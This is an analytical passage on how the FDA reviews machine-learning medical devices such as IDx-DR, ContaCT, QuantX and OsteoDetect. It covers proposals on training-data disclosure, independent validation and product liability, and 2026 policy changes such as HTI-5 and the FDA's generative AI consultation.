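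In the second test, 24 clinicians read x-rays with and without the software, and their average AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 when they used it. Innolitics reports that this test drew on the same database, so it adds evidence about how clinicians use the product but not about how it performs at other hospitals. Rai and colleagues give the number of cases as 400, but Innolitics and a later review by Yuba and Iwasaki give 200.

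### Why the files describe tests better than training

Rai and colleagues concluded that some information about evaluation was generally public, but even summary information about training data and method could be hard to find. The FDA's files support this conclusion, with small corrections for ContaCT.

Developers' secrecy is only one reason for the gap. When the FDA grants a de novo request, it sets special controls, which are conditions for that type of device. For all four devices, it required developers to describe the algorithm to the agency and to summarise the performance tests in the labelling. None of the four sets of controls requires the labelling to describe the training data, so a developer could comply fully without telling users anything about the patients whose data trained the software.

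Hospitals may see more than the public does. The QuantX user manual describes the case database, and ContaCT's manual includes a summary of the algorithm. Rai and colleagues could not find the actual labelling among the documents the FDA had released, so their study measures public disclosure and may understate what a buyer receives.

The sample of four devices is also narrow. All four analyse images with some form of neural network and came from small start-ups. This makes them easy to compare, but a large company might publish more or less. The sample includes no software that works from patients' records and nothing outside the FDA's authority. Rai, Sharma and Silcox knew of no FDA list of machine-learning devices to sample from. They left out Apple's electrocardiograph software and DreaMed Advisor Pro because they could not be confident from the public documents that either used supervised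 learning.

### What a held-out test can miss

The uncertainty about OsteoDetect's database matters because a model can pass a held-out test for the wrong reason. Silcox and colleagues describe a pneumonia experiment by John Zech and coauthors in which scans from a hospital with many cases were more likely to show the disease, so any feature that identified the hospital helped predict it.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 x-rays, one per patient, and 300 patients at the first have pneumonia but only 10 at the second. A model that can recognise the hospital but can't detect pneumonia gives every scan from the first hospital one score and every scan from the second a lower one. Its AUC is about 0.78 on the pooled scans, which looks respectable, but 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than guessing.

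X-rays from a third hospital would expose this model, but a held-out test set does not, because its X-rays come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions.

The protection an independent test offers depends on what makes its data independent. Data from new patients at the same hospital can show whether performance holds up over time, but they contain the same local cues as the training data. The IDx-DR study enrolled new patients at 10 sites, so it offers much better protection than a single-site test, but the public cannot check whether any of those sites had contributed training images. QuantX's separate cases came from three kinds of institution, but the developer had chosen them partly for their difficulty, and the FDA cautioned that the results might not reflect performance in ordinary practice.

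### What later reviews found

Later reviews covered more devices, though they concentrated on testing. Yuba and Iwasaki (2022), in *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*, identified 45 devices that the FDA had authorised to detect, diagnose or triage disease. The FDA had accepted 35 of them based on tests of the software alone, which cannot show how clinicians will respond to its output. Only three of the 45, including IDx-DR, had prospective studies. For the other 42, developers had used existing data.

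The strong evaluation of IDx-DR was therefore unusual, and ContaCT's 300 scans were more typical. For the 16 devices that triage strokes and bleeding in the brain, the average test set contained about 415 images, and the smallest had 198. The two reviewers found a reported AUC for only seven of these devices.

A second review offers some support for the expectation that 510(k) files would contain less detail. Yuba and Iwasaki's *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* (2023) found 69 devices as of June 2022, of which 65 had gone through 510(k) clearance and four through de novo review. It also examined eight products that developers had changed after launch. The public summaries for two versions of Transpara, which detects breast cancer, did not disclose the test method. The summary for a new version of ProFound, another breast cancer program, reported better specificity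 but gave no details of the test.

The reviewers' table gives the number of clinical sites for only seven of the 19 versions of these eight products. Some of these gaps are harmless. The update to IDx-DR, for example, mainly added a training mode, and the developer only had to show that it worked. The missing information about Transpara and ProFound is harder to excuse, because a buyer would need it to judge whether the new version was as good as the old one. A 2022 journal article filled the gap for Transpara 1.7, reporting an AUC of at least 0.93 on 15,000 breast images.

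Neither review scored the disclosure of training data, and both cover devices only up to 2022, so they cannot show whether the FDA's files have become more informative since Rai and colleagues examined them. They do indicate that evaluation data, which the Duke team found to be the best documented, were often limited or missing for other products.

A developer can provide much stronger evidence without giving away its data or model. The developer of GI Genius, software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, tested it in a randomised trial of 685 patients before the FDA authorised it in April 2021. Yuba and Iwasaki report that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they did not. A hospital can learn from the trial what the software adds to a doctor's own examination, which it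 could not learn from the training data alone.

Such a trial can also show that earlier results were too optimistic. Yuba and Iwasaki cite a trial of cataract software in which diagnostic accuracy was lower than in the pilot study. But a trial covers only the version and equipment tested. When the maker of GI Genius extended it to Fujifilm endoscopes, it compared the old and new software on 40 videos, without a new trial, and the FDA cleared the change in 30 days.

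## The proposals on validation, disclosure and oversight

A trial like the one of GI Genius gives hospitals good evidence about a product but gives competitors almost no help in copying it. Rai and colleagues build their proposals on this difference. They chart accountability against reproducibility, meaning how far someone else, including a competitor, could rebuild the model from what the developer has disclosed. An ideal system would combine comprehensive accountability with little reproducibility. Rai and colleagues write that no such system exists, but they think developers can be significantly accountable without disclosing enough for a rival to copy the model.

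Rai, Sharma and Silcox argue that how much a developer should disclose depends partly on risk and partly on who receives the information. They measure risk by the seriousness of the condition and the importance of the software to the decision. A hospital without data scientists may learn about as much from a good summary as from the full training data and source code.

Suppose a program reads the records of patients with hay fever and suggests which of them might do better on a different antihistamine. The condition is minor and the physician makes the choice, so the risk is low. The developer publishes how many patients and clinics the training data came from, the patients' ages and ethnic groups, how it labelled a treatment as successful, the type of model, and results from clinics that supplied no training data. A hospital can compare the patients in the training data with its own. A competitor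 learns roughly what data it would need, but still has to collect them.

Silcox and colleagues mention implanted defibrillators as an example of software that treats patients directly. If a machine-learning model in such a device decided when to shock the heart, a mistake could kill the patient, and no clinician would review the decision first. The developer would publish the same kind of summary and test results, but would also give the FDA its full training data and code, which the agency would keep confidential as trade secrets. An expert outsider could then look for faults that the summary does not show, and competitors still could not rebuild the model.

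The framework is less helpful between these extremes. For example, the FDA reviewed IDx-DR through a route for low to moderate risk devices. Yet the primary care physician is not expected to look at the images, and a patient can lose their sight if the software misses a case. Rai and colleagues would reserve full disclosure for "the highest risk cases" but set no threshold, so the FDA would have to decide where such a product belongs.

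### What the FDA would request and publish

Rai and colleagues first propose that the FDA publish summary information on training data and the training process. This would also help readers tell whether a model in a journal article is the one the agency reviewed, which was unclear for QuantX and OsteoDetect. Silcox and colleagues want the summary to cover patients' demographics, social circumstances, region, other illnesses and genetic markers, as well as the criteria for including data and how the data were labelled. They would put the summary in the device's labelling, where hospitals and clinicians could find it.

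The main weakness of this proposal, which the academic developer points out, is that summaries can miss artifacts in a hospital's data. Including the share of positive cases at each site, which the white paper's list omits, would reduce the problem. That figure could alert a reader that the model might be recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Adding it would take little work, but confirming the suspicion would require a test on data from elsewhere.

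The second proposal is that the FDA should generally ask for an evaluation on data from a source entirely separate from the training data. At a minimum, the agency's public documents should make clear whether the developer used such data. This disclosure is the easiest of all the proposals to defend, because it reveals nothing a competitor could use and one sentence would have settled the doubt about OsteoDetect's "validation database".

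The third, more demanding proposal is that the FDA might ask for the full training data and the trained model's source code in the highest-risk cases. Rai and colleagues accept that the agency has limited capacity to reproduce models, so they suggest that Congress consider funding more capacity. They acknowledge that this is politically difficult because money for one goal is often taken from another, but they do not estimate the cost.

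Without that money, the proposal could do harm, because hospitals that take FDA clearance as a mark of quality might assume that the agency had examined data it had merely stored. But the FDA could benefit from having the data without rebuilding a model. It could check whether the same patients appear in the training and test sets, or count how many patients from a particular group the training set contains, and both tasks are much simpler than retraining a neural network.

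Another option would leave the training data with the developer. *Trust, but Verify* recommends procedures for sharing trade secrets with "trusted third parties", including the FDA. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* points out that the FDA does not yet have a neutral third-party data set for validating developers' models. If it had one, the agency or a contractor could test a locked model on patient data the developer had never seen. The data set would have to stay secret and change regularly so that developers could not tune their models to it.

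### Whether the authors concede too much

Advocates of open-source software would go further. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* argues generally for publishing the code of clinical models. Anyone could then test a model, on many more data sets than one developer or regulator has, and hospitals could adapt it to their own patients. Outside investigators often discover problems in proprietary software only after many hospitals have installed it. On this view, a confidential FDA review is a poor substitute because it relies on one examiner with limited resources.

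Rai and colleagues' likely reply is in a footnote, where they assume that some version of the current intellectual property system will remain and do not consider alternatives such as prizes or comprehensive public funding. Under that system, a developer that gives its model away may be unable to recover the cost of assembling the data. Rai and colleagues could add that none of the five hospitals they interviewed thought it necessarily needed details of the model.

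This is a reasonable answer for commercial products. It is weaker where the public has paid for the data or research, since a funder could make openness a condition of its grant. The framework also leaves out the harm to science that Price and Rai describe. A summary of the training population may satisfy a hospital, but a biologist can't learn from it which pattern the model has found. Price and Rai's essay therefore gives a reason for more openness than accountability alone would require.

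### What hospitals and developers would do

Some of the proposals do not depend on the FDA. Rai and colleagues advise hospitals to remember that the agency has limited capacity and that the "population health management" exemption can cover software that affects individual patients. Hospitals should require summaries of the training data and process, examine them carefully, and generally insist on results from entirely different data. These results are especially important if the training data were poorly collected, badly labelled or unrepresentative. A hospital that has not required such results should at least monitor the software closely once it is in use.

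Silcox and colleagues add several tasks for developers:

- Show that the product is clinically useful as well as accurate. Where the benefit is uncertain, a developer could accept a contract that ties its payment to results.
- Define the structure and meaning of every input. A hospital that records smoking as "yes" or "no" needs to know if the model expects the number of cigarettes a day.
- Tell clinicians how certain a recommendation is and, where possible, which factors weighed most. For automated systems, however, developers should leave out information that users have no training to interpret.

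The white paper also recommends that hospitals be open about their needs and internal problems so that developers can design products that fit the hospitals' work.

Independent testing before purchase shows only how the software performed in another place at an earlier time. Hospitals change their scanners, treatments and record systems, and developers send out updates that may affect one site differently from another. This is a reason to replace one-off external validation with local tests that each hospital repeats at intervals. Rai and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that a hospital may initially rely on a held-out test set if it plans to evaluate the software on its own data. But in their article they treat close monitoring mainly as a fallback for hospitals that lack independent evidence. The white paper is more convincing here because it recommends that developers and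 health systems monitor performance together in every case.

However, repeated local testing cannot replace independent evidence at every hospital. If a program's sensitivity is about 87%, as in the tests of ContaCT and IDx-DR, a hospital needs roughly 174 patients with the disease to estimate it to within five percentage points. Where one scan in ten shows the disease, the hospital would need about 1,740 scans with confirmed diagnoses for each round of testing. A large medical centre might manage this, but a small hospital might take years to collect the cases and would have to depend on results from elsewhere in the meantime.

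Small hospitals would gain most from learning about failures at other sites. Silcox and colleagues want developers and health systems to share information about limitations, adverse events and near misses. They suggest that a central third party could hold evaluations of products, but they do not say who would collect reports of failures. They also do not explain why a company would volunteer reports that a competitor could use in a sales pitch or an injured patient's lawyer could use in court.

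### Product liability

The prospect of a lawsuit can also change what a developer does before anyone is hurt. Rai and colleagues found that both developers and hospitals were quite concerned about tort liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The article covers claims against developers but not negligence claims against physicians.

The two most important kinds of product liability claim are design defect and failure to warn. A product has a design defect if the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. Failing to collect appropriate training data might count as such a defect. A failure-to-warn claim applies when the developer breaches its duty to tell users about dangers and explain how to use the product safely. In health care, the developer owes the warning to the professional, who acts as an intermediary between the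 product and the patient. The developer might warn that the model works only with certain kinds of input, or state how certain a particular recommendation is.

Rai and colleagues propose that disclosure should strengthen a developer's legal defence. Rigorous, independent validation results for each demographic group might help against a design claim, and clear warnings might help against a failure-to-warn claim. Neither would require the developer to reveal key trade secrets. They base this on the principle that whoever could have prevented the harm should be responsible for it.

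This works well for warnings. If a developer tells a hospital not to use its software on images from portable x-ray machines and the hospital does so anyway, the hospital was better placed to prevent the error. It works less well for bad test results. If a developer publishes figures showing that its software misses twice as many cancers in Black patients as in white patients, and sells it regardless, it is harder to claim that the developer hid the problem. But the figures also show that the harm was foreseeable, and a patient could argue that more representative training data would have been a reasonable alternative. Developers with bad results would therefore have less reason to publish than those with good results, even though hospitals most need to see the bad ones.

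Federal law may also block the claim. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest FDA route, typically prevents people from suing under state law over injuries from the device. Under Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), clearance through the 510(k) route does not. Rai and colleagues knew of no case that had settled whether de novo review does.

The liability proposal is therefore weakest for the riskiest software. The defibrillator in the earlier example would probably need premarket approval, so its developer would face little risk from state product liability claims and would gain little from a stronger defence against them. Patients would depend almost entirely on the FDA's review, and the agency may lack the staff to make full use of the data it could request.

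For other devices, a patient first has to persuade a court that software is a product. Rai and colleagues give three reasons why successful claims have been rare: courts may see software as an information service, its failures have historically caused financial loss more often than physical injury, and it is hard to prove that a specific defect caused the harm. Claims over software built into a physical product have met fewer obstacles, as in the lawsuits over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Scholars cited in the article see no good reason to treat standalone software differently.

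Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, suggest that FDA regulation could make state courts more likely to treat clinical software as a product. They also say that the question has long been contested and that courts have been reluctant to treat software this way. Since this is largely a matter of state law, courts in different states may disagree. If Evans and Pasquale are right, when the FDA doesn't regulate a piece of software, patients lose both the agency's review and an argument for calling the software a product.

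Uncertainty about liability also affects how clinicians use software. Silcox and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis concluding that physicians are legally safest if they use medical AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. A physician who uses it only that way gets little benefit when the software is right and the usual approach is wrong.

### Federal policy in late 2026

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required something close to the summaries that Rai and colleagues wanted hospitals to demand. It applies to federally certified electronic health record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programs. If the software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, users must be able to see 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the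 tool, its intended use and known limits, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The rule applies whether or not the FDA regards a tool as a device, so it can cover software that the agency does not review. It requires disclosure to users but not to the public.

The requirement is about to end. On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule eliminates these disclosures, often called AI "model cards". ONC had proposed a broader overhaul in December 2025, but scaled it back significantly while keeping most of the core aims, according to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification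 requirements*. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies the changes on the grounds that they reduce burdens, give developers and health care providers more flexibility and support innovation. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the AI disclosures cost. Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 items in their contracts, and vendors that have already compiled them could continue to supply them cheaply. But a hospital that did not know what to ask for could rely on the federal list, and after the change it will have to draw up its own.

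The FDA is still consulting on policy for newer systems. On 18 August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices to seek views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes the FDA's approach to risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The approach considers how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, which resemble the two factors that Rai and colleagues used. The Chamber calls the approach "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wants the FDA to refine it.

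Generative AI makes one of the Duke proposals harder to carry out. Rai and colleagues assumed that the developer of a device holds its training data. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's general-purpose model may never have seen that model's training data, so it could not give them to the FDA. The agency would have to ask the other firm or rely more on testing the finished product.

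The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument fits the principle behind Rai and colleagues' liability proposal, but only for harms that the maker can prevent. A maker knows how it built and tested the device, but it may not find out that the software has stopped working properly unless the hospital tells it about changes such as replacing a scanner or having staff record diagnoses differently.
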